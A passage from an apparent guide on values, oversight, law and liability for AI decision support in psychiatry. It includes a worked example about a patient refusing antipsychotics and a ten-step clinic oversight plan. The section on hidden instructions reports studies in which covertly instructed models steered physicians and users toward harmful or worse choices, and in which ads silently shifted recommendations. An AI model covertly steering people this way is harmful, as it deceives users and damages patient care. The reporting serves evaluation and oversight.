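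A process cannot remove a real conflict, and when discussion fails, the psychiatrist usually has more power than the patient. The process still suits work with AI because it makes people say what they are weighing, which has to be stated explicitly for software.

### How values get into a tool

A tool's developers make a value judgement when they choose an outcome. If they rank treatments by remission, they assume that symptoms matter most, although a patient may care more about keeping a job. Even in PETRUSHKA, where patients answer questions about side effects, the overall weight given to side effects is fixed.

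A threshold for action also puts a price on each kind of error. Let *F* be the harm done by a false alarm, *M* the harm done by a missed case, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting has one of *pM*, so acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a relapse is nine times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, the clinic should call everyone whose risk of relapse is above 10%. The threshold for considering an admission should be much higher. Any threshold should rise if acting only sometimes prevents the harm.

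The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values implied by an existing alert threshold. The suicide alert at Vanderbilt appeared at an estimated risk of 2%, which makes sense if missing an attempt is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary alert (0.98 / 0.02). Neurologists might accept that ratio, but somebody has to calculate it before they can discuss it.

Training data carry values that no one chose. According to *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, language models judged the same depression as more severe, and were more likely to suggest a therapist, when researchers asked in English instead of Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people. A bilingual psychiatrist could therefore get different recommendations for the same patient, even though neither contained a factual error.

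Differences by race are harder to defend. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four models ten psychiatric cases in three versions, which left out the patient's race, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* reports that the models recommended different treatments for Black patients. Ten cases can show that this happens, but not how often. Recommendations should depend on what patients want, which can't be inferred from their race.

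The AI's advice can also reflect the interests of whoever pays. A group of specialists at the RAISE Symposium, a meeting on AI in healthcare, proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels. The labels would separate individual-care values, such as a patient's tolerance of risk, from allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and the company's business model. An insurer's instruction to prefer the cheapest suitable drug reflects an allocative value. The instruction may be reasonable in a service with a fixed budget, but the psychiatrist and the patient should know about it.

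### Hidden instructions and commercial interests

Companies that build on a language model usually give it instructions that users do not see. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how much harm such instructions could do. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about cases from neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. The physicians all had expertise in that field. Each used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one meant to steer them towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

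| | Instructed to help | Instructed to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. A vendor is unlikely to instruct its product to harm patients, so these figures are weak evidence of how often steering happens, but they show that having the final say will not protect clinicians from being steered.

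Patients are also unlikely to notice when an AI tool steers them towards a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as how to handle low self-esteem. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting worse options, such as avoidance or self-blame in the emotional cases. They raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the emotional cases, 86.5% and 75.6% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor test of whether a tool serves its users.

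Manipulation may not show in the instructions either. Roy Perlis, the psychiatrist who led the tests of language models for bipolar depression, published *Silent manipulation of mental health treatment recommendations from a large language model* in November 2026. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that a model's recommendations for treating depression can shift without any change to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its prompt (the text it receives). A clinic that checked only the model's version and instructions would miss such a change, so it would have to test the model's answers.

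Ordinary advertising can have a similar effect. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 medical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from zero to 100%. When the models answered in free text, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

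The advertisements often changed the choice among suitable drugs but did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones. A reviewer who looks only for errors would miss this effect. Choosing an antidepressant usually means choosing among several suitable drugs. The study did not test whether the changed recommendations affect prescriptions or patients' health.

Models may favour certain products even without an advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models preferred familiar brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, this preference raised costs substantially. Flathers and colleagues cite another study in which the care models recommended cost about three times as much as the care the treating physicians chose. An insurer might want to correct this with its own instructions,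 and a clinic should test the effect of those too.

### What chatbots tell clinicians, caregivers and patients

*Curbside Chatbots* is the largest audit so far of the mental health treatments that language models recommend. Flathers and colleagues, most of them at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, wrote 19 cases in three versions each: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Seventeen cases involved a disorder. The other two, a recent bereavement and a stressful period, needed little or no treatment. Each case ended with one of five questions: an open question about what the model would recommend, or a specific one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps.

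The researchers gave each of 41 models every combination three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Another language model listed the treatments in each answer, and it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). The audit had no answer key, because experts often disagree about the right treatment.

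Models mostly recommended what they rated well, but they gave clinicians more information than they gave patients. The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder.

| | Clinician asks | Caregiver asks | Patient asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine recommended, question about medication | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| Lisdexamfetamine recommended, open question | 92% | 36% | 18% |
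| Brand name Zoloft used when the answer names sertraline | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Brand name Abilify used when the answer names aripiprazole | 13% | 31% | 37% |

Twenty of the rated models never recommended the drug to a patient who asked the open question, even though they rated it as suitable for that patient, with an average score of +2.2. When the models did mention it to patients or caregivers, they usually referred the person to a prescriber and almost never gave a dose.

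Part of the difference could come from the wording, because the clinician's version always named the disorder, while most of the patients' and caregivers' versions only described symptoms. This cannot explain the whole gap for lisdexamfetamine, because the models recommended it to 79% of patients who asked about medication using the same description.

Telling patients less conflicts with honesty and autonomy, since a patient who does not know that a drug exists cannot ask for it. But it may also protect patients, because someone who reports bingeing may have bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and the models themselves rated the drug below zero for all three. Flathers and colleagues do not settle whether patients should be told less. They point out that deliberately telling clinicians more would require the software to identify who is asking, and that guessing from the person's writing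 would be unreliable and possibly unfair.

Models also advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, against 66% of answers to clinicians. They do not recommend treatment indiscriminately. In reply to the open question, they suggested an average of 1.6 treatments for the stressful period, compared with 11.8 across all cases. The exception was apps, where models recommended Headspace, a commercial meditation app, in 84% of answers about the stressed person. This could reflect marketing or how often Headspace appears in the training data.

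The audit used the models without the extra instructions and web search that consumer products add, and only in American English from US accounts, so patients may see different answers. Even so, a psychiatrist who wants to know what a patient has probably read should type the question as the patient would, because a clinician's wording may produce quite a different answer.

### Can a questionnaire reveal a model's values?

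Early attempts to measure models' values used questionnaires designed for people. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) used one based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. It has 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks everyone should follow the rules, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. In August 2023, the researchers had four models complete it ten times each and compared the results with those of 53,472 people in 49 countries.

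All four models gave more weight than people did to universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone) and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues worried that a model that puts a lot of weight on universalism might encourage unconditional acceptance when this is clinically unwise. The models' value profiles also predicted their answers to mental health dilemmas in which values conflicted.

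This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. The researchers also asked each model what personality its creators had wanted it to have, so the answers may describe a public image more than the advice the model gives. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) is much larger, scoring 106 models on ten Schwartz values with about 31.8 million queries, but it still relies on a questionnaire.

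*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about values with the choices they made. The study gave ten models 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and a choice of actions for each, with every action expressing a different value. The values that models endorsed on the questionnaire correlated only weakly with those behind their choices (0.32 on average). Among 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was 0.41, so people are not much more consistent.

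The scenarios covered work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics, but not psychiatric treatment, which may explain why the result differs from the earlier one. A clinic that wants to know how a tool handles a patient who refuses medication should therefore test it on a case like that.

Huang and colleagues also found that all ten models, American and Chinese, made almost identical choices on average, while people varied enormously. If this also holds in psychiatry, a psychiatrist who consults a second model will not get advice based on different values.

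Treatment advice may be less uniform. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, with and without a stated patient preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

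Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, although it is 13% to 27% of the paper's own four-point range. A modest shift is not necessarily wrong, because a preference cannot make an ineffective treatment work. The direction of the shift is more informative than its size. Where Basu had predicted which way the advice should move, Gemini's advice moved that way in 62.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in all of them.

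Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before it answered did not help. Scoring each option against those values may have helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. This was a pilot study with two cases and self-rated scores, but it still gives a good reason not to take "I have considered your preferences" as evidence that the advice reflects them.

### One refusal, two recommendations

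Suppose Marek, 31, hears voices and believes his neighbours are watching him. He works part-time, eats and sleeps normally, and has never harmed himself or anyone else. He declines antipsychotic medication because an earlier drug made him gain 15 kilograms and left him too slow to play the guitar. The psychiatrist finds that Marek understands the decision and can weigh it up.

A prediction model puts his chance of needing hospital admission within six months at 40% without medication and 20% with it. These figures are invented. A decision-support system then adds up the expected harm of each choice:

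*harm without medication* = 0.40 × *H*
*harm with medication* = 0.20 × *H* + *B*

*H* is how bad an admission would be, and *B* is the burden of taking the drug, including the loss of control if Marek takes it under pressure. Medication is the better option when *B* is less than 0.20 × *H*.

The psychiatrist can find the weights by asking how far the drug would have to lower the risk of admission to be worth taking. Marek says at least 30 percentage points. The psychiatrist would recommend it for a reduction of 10. If *H* is set at 10, the drug's burden is 3 for Marek and 1 for the psychiatrist.

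| | Psychiatrist's weights | Marek's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission without and with medication | 40% and 20% | 40% and 20% |
| Harm without medication | 4 | 4 |
| Harm with medication | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Recommendation | Start an antipsychotic now | No medication for now; therapy, weekly visits and a crisis plan |

The facts are the same in both columns, so a system that showed only "start an antipsychotic" would present the psychiatrist's values as a medical finding.

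Facts still matter under either set of weights. If Marek stopped eating and his risk without medication rose to 70%, the harm without it would be 7, and medication would be the better choice even with his weights. A different drug may also resolve the dispute. If it caused less weight gain and slowing, Marek might put its burden at 1.5. The harm with medication would then be 3.5, and both sets of weights would favour trying it. Values-based practice aims at this kind of result, which the psychiatrist reaches by asking why Marek refuses.

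The calculation includes hospital admission but leaves out a lot, such as the distress the voices cause, and Marek may find it hard to put a number on his freedom. The psychiatrist should use it to start the conversation, never to decide on compulsory treatment. If Marek could not make the decision himself, the psychiatrist could not simply substitute their own weights. The better guide would be what he said he wanted when he was well, within the limits of the law.

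### Whose side is the tool on?

A tool can agree with the clinician and still work against the patient. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 42 US psychiatrists and family doctors. One family doctor looked forward to showing patients the computer's output because it could "help persuade some of those people that it's not just me". But if the tool uses the doctor's own weights, its output is not an independent opinion, and Marek would be getting his psychiatrist's opinion a second time, expressed as a percentage.

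Some of the same doctors expected patients to defer too much to AI-supported advice, according to *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (2025). Others expected patients to agree with the AI rather than with them, which one psychiatrist thought would lead to a good discussion. The interviews took place in early 2022, before most doctors had used a chatbot, and included no patients.

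Patients have reason to be wary. *Experiences of Dissensus* summarises research in which people who use mental health services wanted full information and an active part in decisions, but often had less say than they wanted and felt able to have. A clinic that sets up its AI without patients builds that imbalance into the software. Patients should therefore help to choose the clinic's default settings, and each patient should be able to see the recommendation under their own weights. A patient who disagrees also needs someone other than the treating psychiatrist to turn to, such as an independent advocate.

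A tool that simply obeyed the patient would not solve the problem, because during a manic episode Joan might set the burden of every drug at the maximum and the harm of overspending at zero. While well, she could write down how she wants her doctors to weigh these burdens and harms if she starts sleeping three hours a night. This protects her from the illness without leaving the decisions entirely to her psychiatrist, although she may bitterly reject her earlier instructions during the episode.

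### Putting the values in writing

Before a clinic uses a tool, staff and patients can write one page that states what outcome the tool should pursue, how bad they consider each kind of error, who pays for the tool, and which decisions it must not influence. The clinic should ask the vendor to disclose any hidden instructions, advertising and payments from drug companies. If the vendor refuses, the clinic can still test for their effects.

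It does this with pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail. Only some of these differences should change the advice.

| What differs between the two versions | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The patient fears weight gain, or fears relapse | The advice moves towards what the patient wants |
| Race, or another personal detail with no bearing on the treatment | No change |
| An advertisement or a brand name | No change |
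| The insurer's name | No change, unless the written page allows it |
| A clinician or the patient asks | The wording may differ, but the suitable options stay the same |

Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the clinic should run each version several times and compare the differences between versions with the differences between runs of the same version. If 60 pairs that should match show no change beyond this run-to-run variation, the true rate of unwanted changes for similar cases is probably below about 5% (3 / 60). The clinic should repeat the test every month and after updates, since advice can shift without a visible change to the model. It should also keep some cases secret from the vendor, which might otherwise tune the product to pass.

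During a consultation, the psychiatrist can show the patient a short list of what the system weighed and what it left out. In Marek's case, the screen should show both columns of the table. He might notice that the system counts his admissions but doesn't consider whether he can play the guitar.

If they still disagree, the record should say so in terms that Marek would accept as fair:

> Marek declines antipsychotic medication. He understands that his estimated risk of admission within six months is 40% without medication and 20% with it. He would take it if it lowered the risk by at least 30 percentage points, while I would recommend it for a reduction of 10. The AI system favoured medication when it used my weights and no medication when it used his. We agreed on weekly visits and therapy, and will discuss medication again if he stops eating, sleeping or going to work. His care here continues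 whatever he decides. Marek has read this entry.

The last two sentences protect continued care and honesty, which a risk calculation would have left out. The clinic can also use these entries to count how often the system's default recommendation matched the psychiatrist's view. If it did in 45 of 50 disputes, the system's settings probably reflect the staff's values more than the patients', and staff and patients should revise them together.

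## Setting up oversight and assigning responsibility

Somebody at the clinic needs the authority to change an AI tool's settings and to switch it off if necessary. A clinical director should choose that person before signing a contract, because the same person should decide what the tool may do and whether it has passed its tests.

*How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a short guide from Physicians Postgraduate Press, sets out much of the work that follows, from defining the tool's purpose to training staff. It offers expert advice but no test results. Some further requirements come from law, such as the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which restricts therapists' use of AI task by task. Others come from professional bodies, such as the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, whose *Policy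 Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) calls for testing in real clinics.

### Ten steps in order

If Joan's clinic wanted software that interviews new patients by text before their first appointment, the director would have to take the steps below. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the support for individual steps ranges from a statute to common sense.

| Step | What supports it | Finished when |
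|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an accountable clinician | Clinicians remain accountable for care that AI informs, according to the oversight guide | A psychiatrist and a deputy have weekly hours for the job and can stop the tool without asking anyone |
| 2. State the permitted use | The guide's first step; Illinois law | One page lists the patients, tasks and banned uses, and the software's settings match it |
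| 3. Test on local patients | The child psychiatrists' academy asks for it; the Vanderbilt suicide model performed differently in different clinics | The tool has met a pass mark that the clinic wrote down beforehand |
| 4. Settle consent and data handling | Illinois law on recorded sessions; privacy law | Patients can refuse without waiting longer, and the contract states who keeps the data and for how long |
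| 5. Define escalation | The guide calls for it but gives no response times | A test alert on a Friday evening has reached a clinician in time |
| 6. Train staff | A 20-hour course did not fully protect physicians from faulty advice, so lectures are not enough | Every user has reviewed summaries with planted errors and seen which ones they missed |
| 7. Log errors and near misses | The guide asks clinics to document how AI influences decisions | Staff can file a report in a minute, and someone replies to each one |
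| 8. Audit by patient group | The VA's first suicide model drew criticism for overlooking women | Each group has enough cases for a fair comparison |
| 9. Recheck after each update | A model's advice can shift without any visible change | The new version has passed the same test cases before patients use it |
| 10. Set the condition for switching off | Utah's newer pilots return to full physician review after a severe adverse event | The trigger is in writing, and the clinic has worked for a day without the tool |

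### Before the first patient

The accountable clinician should use the tool, take no money from the vendor and not be judged on how much the tool saves. A director could do this job, but someone under pressure to fill appointments will find it harder to stop the use of software that frees up staff time.

The page on permitted use can be short:

> Before the first visit, the software may ask adults referred to the outpatient clinic about their history. It may not interview anyone who is under 18, in hospital or referred as an emergency. It does not give patients a diagnosis or advice. Whatever the summary contains, a psychiatrist asks again about suicidal thoughts, past mania, alcohol and drugs. Nobody may use the interview to delay, shorten or refuse an appointment.

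The last sentence is there because a clinic with a long waiting list will soon be tempted to rank patients by their summaries, and nobody has tested the software for that use.

For the local test, the clinic could run the software with 60 new patients who agree to take part. Psychiatrists take a full history as usual and see the AI's summary only afterwards. They then count the omissions and errors in the summary that would have changed the diagnosis, the urgency or the treatment. At 15 minutes each, the comparisons take 15 hours in total. The clinic should set the pass mark before the test, because it is easy to excuse a poor result once the contract is nearly signed. Sixty patients are enough to reveal common omissions but not rare dangers, so the clinic also needs to test the software on simulated patients in crisis.

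The definition of consent in the Illinois Act is a good standard for clinics anywhere. Under it, consent must be written, specific, freely given and revocable, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count. A memo from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a Florida bill under which therapists would need written consent at least 24 hours before recording a session. A clinic can give patients that much time at no cost by sending the form with the appointment letter.

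The form should also explain what the vendor does with the answers. The oversight guide advises clinicians to find out how a vendor stores and shares data and whether it uses that data to improve its model. In the United States, a clinic covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA needs a written agreement with any vendor that handles patient records on its behalf. If the vendor cannot say where it would store an interview with Joan, the clinic should not buy the product.

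Escalation needs response times, and the clinic will have to set its own. These are reasonable starting points:

| What the patient reports | Who responds | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to end their life or hurt someone now | The on-call clinician phones, and calls emergency services if nobody answers | Within 15 minutes |
| Suicidal thoughts without present intent, or signs of mania or psychosis | The duty psychiatrist | The same day |
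| Distress about the interview itself | A nurse or the patient's own clinician | The next working day |

The clinic should estimate the number of calls before it commits to these times. If 40 new patients a week use the software and one in ten triggers the second row, the duty psychiatrist has four extra calls a week. If the local test suggests twenty calls a week, the clinic needs more staff or fewer interviews.

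### Once patients are using it

A near miss is an error caught before it did harm. If the psychiatrist corrects a false "no past mania" in Joan's summary, Joan comes to no harm, but a colleague may overlook the same error next week. A useful report gives the software version, what the AI wrote, what was true, who noticed the error and whether it reached the patient.

A short error log may mean that staff are not reporting errors. Suppose the software conducts 200 interviews a month and the log contains three errors. If an audit of 50 summaries finds errors in six (12%), about 24 summaries a month probably contain errors, and staff report only one in eight. They may be too busy or expect blame. The clinic can encourage reports by telling staff what it changed because of earlier ones.

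Audits that compare patient groups need more cases than clinics tend to expect. Suppose 10% of patients need an interpreter, and the software makes errors in 20% of their summaries and 10% of everyone else's. A random sample of 300 summaries would contain about 30 from this group. There is a 12% chance that three or fewer of those 30 would contain errors, which would make the software seem to work equally well for both groups. With 100 summaries from the group, the chance of this mistake falls below 1%. Checking equal numbers from each group is therefore better than sampling in proportion. The clinic should also count the patients who refused the interview or didn't finish it, because they don't appear in any audit of summaries.

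The contract should require the vendor to announce each new version in advance and keep the old one available until the clinic has tested the new one. The clinic can reuse its simulated patients for these tests. If the vendor refuses these terms, the clinic will have to test at regular intervals instead, and some patients will always be using an unchecked version.

The condition for switching the software off should cover both single events and error rates. For example, the clinic might switch it off if it fails to flag even one patient in danger, or if more than five of 50 audited summaries have serious omissions. The clinic also needs to be able to work without the software, so it should run for a full day with the software off before relying on it.

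### What the professional bodies ask for

A director might consult the positions published by three psychiatric organisations. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) says that AI should support treatment without replacing clinicians, that health data should be safeguarded, and that people with experience of mental illness should be involved in designing the systems. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry approved its statement in June 2026, and DGPPN, the German psychiatric society, published a position paper on 3 November 2026.

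All three expect AI to improve care if it meets certain standards. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026) reports that DGPPN wants safe, effective systems developed specifically for people with mental illness. DGPPN's press release *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026) contrasts such systems with ChatGPT and Claude, which many people ask for advice even though they were not developed to treat mental disorders.

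That distinction is useful for patients but less so for a clinic choosing a product. Many specialised tools run on a general language model with added instructions or training, so a "purpose-built" tool may differ only slightly from a general one. The director still has to ask whether anyone has tested the finished product on patients like the clinic's own.

The statements differ on what to tell patients. The American Psychiatric Association wants patients informed if AI is "driving" clinical decisions. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry wants physicians and health systems to disclose any use of AI in patient care. An AI scribe is not meant to drive decisions, so a psychiatrist could follow the Association's statement without telling patients about the scribe. The Academy's rule is better because a scribe's draft note can influence a decision without anyone intending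 it to.

They also seem to disagree about data from phones and wearable devices. The American Psychiatric Association says that generating diagnoses or risk scores from patients' own data, such as their social media use, may carry high or unacceptable risk. Peter Zwanzger, the German paper's lead author, told Deutsches Ärzteblatt that data from smartwatches and other sensors could help detect a crisis or relapse earlier. Both could be right if the patient has agreed to the monitoring and an alert leads only to a phone call. A clinic that wants to use such data will have to set those conditions itself.

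The two American statements leave out most of the figures a director needs, including an acceptable error rate, a number of test cases, a response time for emergencies and a limit on how many AI outputs one clinician may review. The American Psychiatric Association wants every system labelled as minimal, medium, high or unacceptable risk, but does not specify who should assign the labels. The academy wants audits to ensure that automated systems do not override clinical judgement. Such audits protect patients from an insurer's software, but they do not help a psychiatrist who disagrees with an AI that has been right more often than the psychiatrist has.

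### US law: what therapists may still do in Illinois

An Illinois Act has restricted AI in therapy since August 2025. A licensed professional may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as preparing therapy notes. The professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The Act bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, communicating therapeutically with clients, generating treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved, and detecting emotions or mental states. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

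Applied to the tools a psychiatric clinic might buy, these rules give uneven results.

| Use of AI by a covered professional | Probable position in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Appointment reminders and billing | Allowed |
| Draft note from a recorded session | Allowed, with written notice of the AI's purpose and written consent |
| "Affect flat" in that note, inferred from the patient's voice | Banned as detection of a mental state |
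| List of treatment options for the professional | Apparently allowed if the professional reviews and approves it |
| Text interview before the first visit | Banned, since therapeutic communication includes interactions intended to diagnose |
| Suicide risk score from old records | Unclear, because predicting an event may not count as detecting a mental state |

Joan's clinic could therefore not let its psychologists or social workers use the interview software in Illinois. The law is less clear about its psychiatrists. The definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, advanced practice psychiatric nurses and any other professional authorised to provide therapy "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so the four bans may not apply to them. But another section reserves therapy, defined broadly enough to include psychiatric diagnosis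 and treatment, for licensed professionals. Read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from treating patients at all, which can hardly be the intention. A director in Illinois should get written legal advice. Until then, the safest policy is to apply the limits to everyone, although this would rule out the interview software.

Other states have since passed their own versions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes Nevada's law as a ban on offering AI systems programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists that year's new laws.

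| State | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | No AI advertised or presented as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on how psychotherapy providers use AI | 12 August 2026 |
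| Rhode Island | No AI therapeutic decisions or treatment plans made independently | 1 January 2027 |

Penalties also vary by state. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025) lists a $15,000 penalty for violations in Nevada. In Tennessee, the civil penalty is $5,000 per violation and people can also sue, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. Utah permits mental health chatbots under certain rules. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, concludes that the same product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another. An online clinic therefore has to check where each patient is at the time of the appointment.

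California nearly joined these states. Its bill, SB 903, would have limited psychotherapy providers to specified uses of AI, such as administrative support. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the sponsors. These groups know the risks, but they also have an interest in reserving therapy for their members. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 before the governor vetoed it on 30 September.

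### The FDA and decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must display or analyse medical information. It must be intended to support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

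A program that displays guideline rules meets the last condition fairly easily. A neural network like Aifred's meets it less easily, because no psychiatrist can retrace its calculations. Software that infers depression from a patient's voice may fail the first condition. The exemption does not cover software intended for patients, but many consumer chatbots escape FDA oversight because their makers market them as wellness products.

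The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the recommendation, not on whether clinicians do so in practice. In the experiments with planted errors, physicians could check the advice and still followed it when it was wrong. A director should not take an exemption as evidence of safety. FDA clearance is not enough either. The oversight guide warns that monitoring of cleared products after sale remains limited. The vendor should state in writing whether its product is cleared, exempt or sold for wellness, and for which uses.

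On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee, which can advise the agency but not make rules, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Trainum (2025) presented the American Psychiatric Association's view in *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health*. The recommendations included a standard "AI facts label", mandatory clinician involvement in high-risk uses, and monitoring after products go on sale. Trainum also warned that HIPAA does not protect what people tell a wellness product. The presentation was more specific than the association's 2024 statement, but it left open what the clinicians should do and how many patients each could supervise.

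### European law

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk, but the main duties for these systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date covers AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices.

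When the duties begin, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They will also have to monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Developers will have to design their systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias and override the output. A clinic that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will still be using the product on both dates, so it should ask for these features now. EU rules on data protection and medical devices already apply.

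National rules can be stricter for therapy. The Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin, the city's professional chamber for psychotherapists, notes that German rules require doctors and psychotherapists in the public insurance system to provide their services personally. Psychotherapy must in principle take place in direct personal contact. A German clinic could use AI to prepare for a session but would struggle to justify billing for one that a chatbot conducted.

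### Who answers when a signed recommendation harms a patient

Suppose Peter's psychiatrist had missed the heart clinic's letter and accepted the system's first choice, escitalopram, and Peter had developed a dangerous heart rhythm.

In most countries, a patient who sues for negligence has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The court would ask what a careful psychiatrist would have done with the same information. A psychiatrist who signed off on the software's recommendation is therefore not automatically negligent, but can't be excused just because the software recommended it. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence as well as its own mistakes, such as unsafe staffing. A vendor may be liable for a defective product or for false statements about what it does.

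There is little case law on AI advice in psychiatry, and rules differ between countries and states. Who is likely to be held responsible depends on facts unrelated to who signed.

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The screen stated that the system ignores heart tracings, and the psychiatrist did not look for any | The psychiatrist, and the clinic as employer |
| The clinic had received the letter but nobody had added it to the record | Mainly the clinic |
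| The vendor had promised a check for heart risks, and an update disabled it | The vendor, and perhaps the clinic if it skipped its own recheck |
| Nobody had tested Peter's heart, and there was no reason to | Possibly nobody |

The oversight guide also warns against negligent delegation, which means handing over a task without good reason to believe the recipient can do it safely. The warning applies to directors as well as psychiatrists. A director who bought the system after watching a demonstration would have a much weaker defence than one who could produce the local test, its pass mark and the rechecks.

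Professional bodies and lawmakers assign responsibility differently. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible even for how the system uses data, which they have no practical way to monitor. The American Psychiatric Association wants developers held liable when they injure a patient by ignoring evidence-based practice and standards of care. European law is moving in that direction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to mental health. An injured patient must still prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

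Contracts can shift the cost back to the clinic. A vendor may describe its product as "for information only" and require the customer to pay any claims. The director should refuse a clause that makes the signing clinician solely responsible, and ask the vendor to cover claims caused by defects. The contract should also give the clinic access to the logs after an incident, because nobody can tell which row of the table applies without the exact output and software version. The director may also want to ask the malpractice insurer in writing whether its policy covers work done with the tool.

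Psychiatrists may fear blame for rejecting correct AI advice as well as for accepting wrong advice. A short note explaining their decision protects them in both cases. Peter's actual psychiatrist recorded why escitalopram was unsuitable, and that note would have been good evidence of reasonable care if bupropion had harmed him.

### Is the human in the loop only there to take the blame?

Critics object that keeping a "human in the loop" mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They argue that the vendor makes a sale and the clinic works faster, while the psychiatrist who signs off is blamed for errors that almost anyone would have missed.

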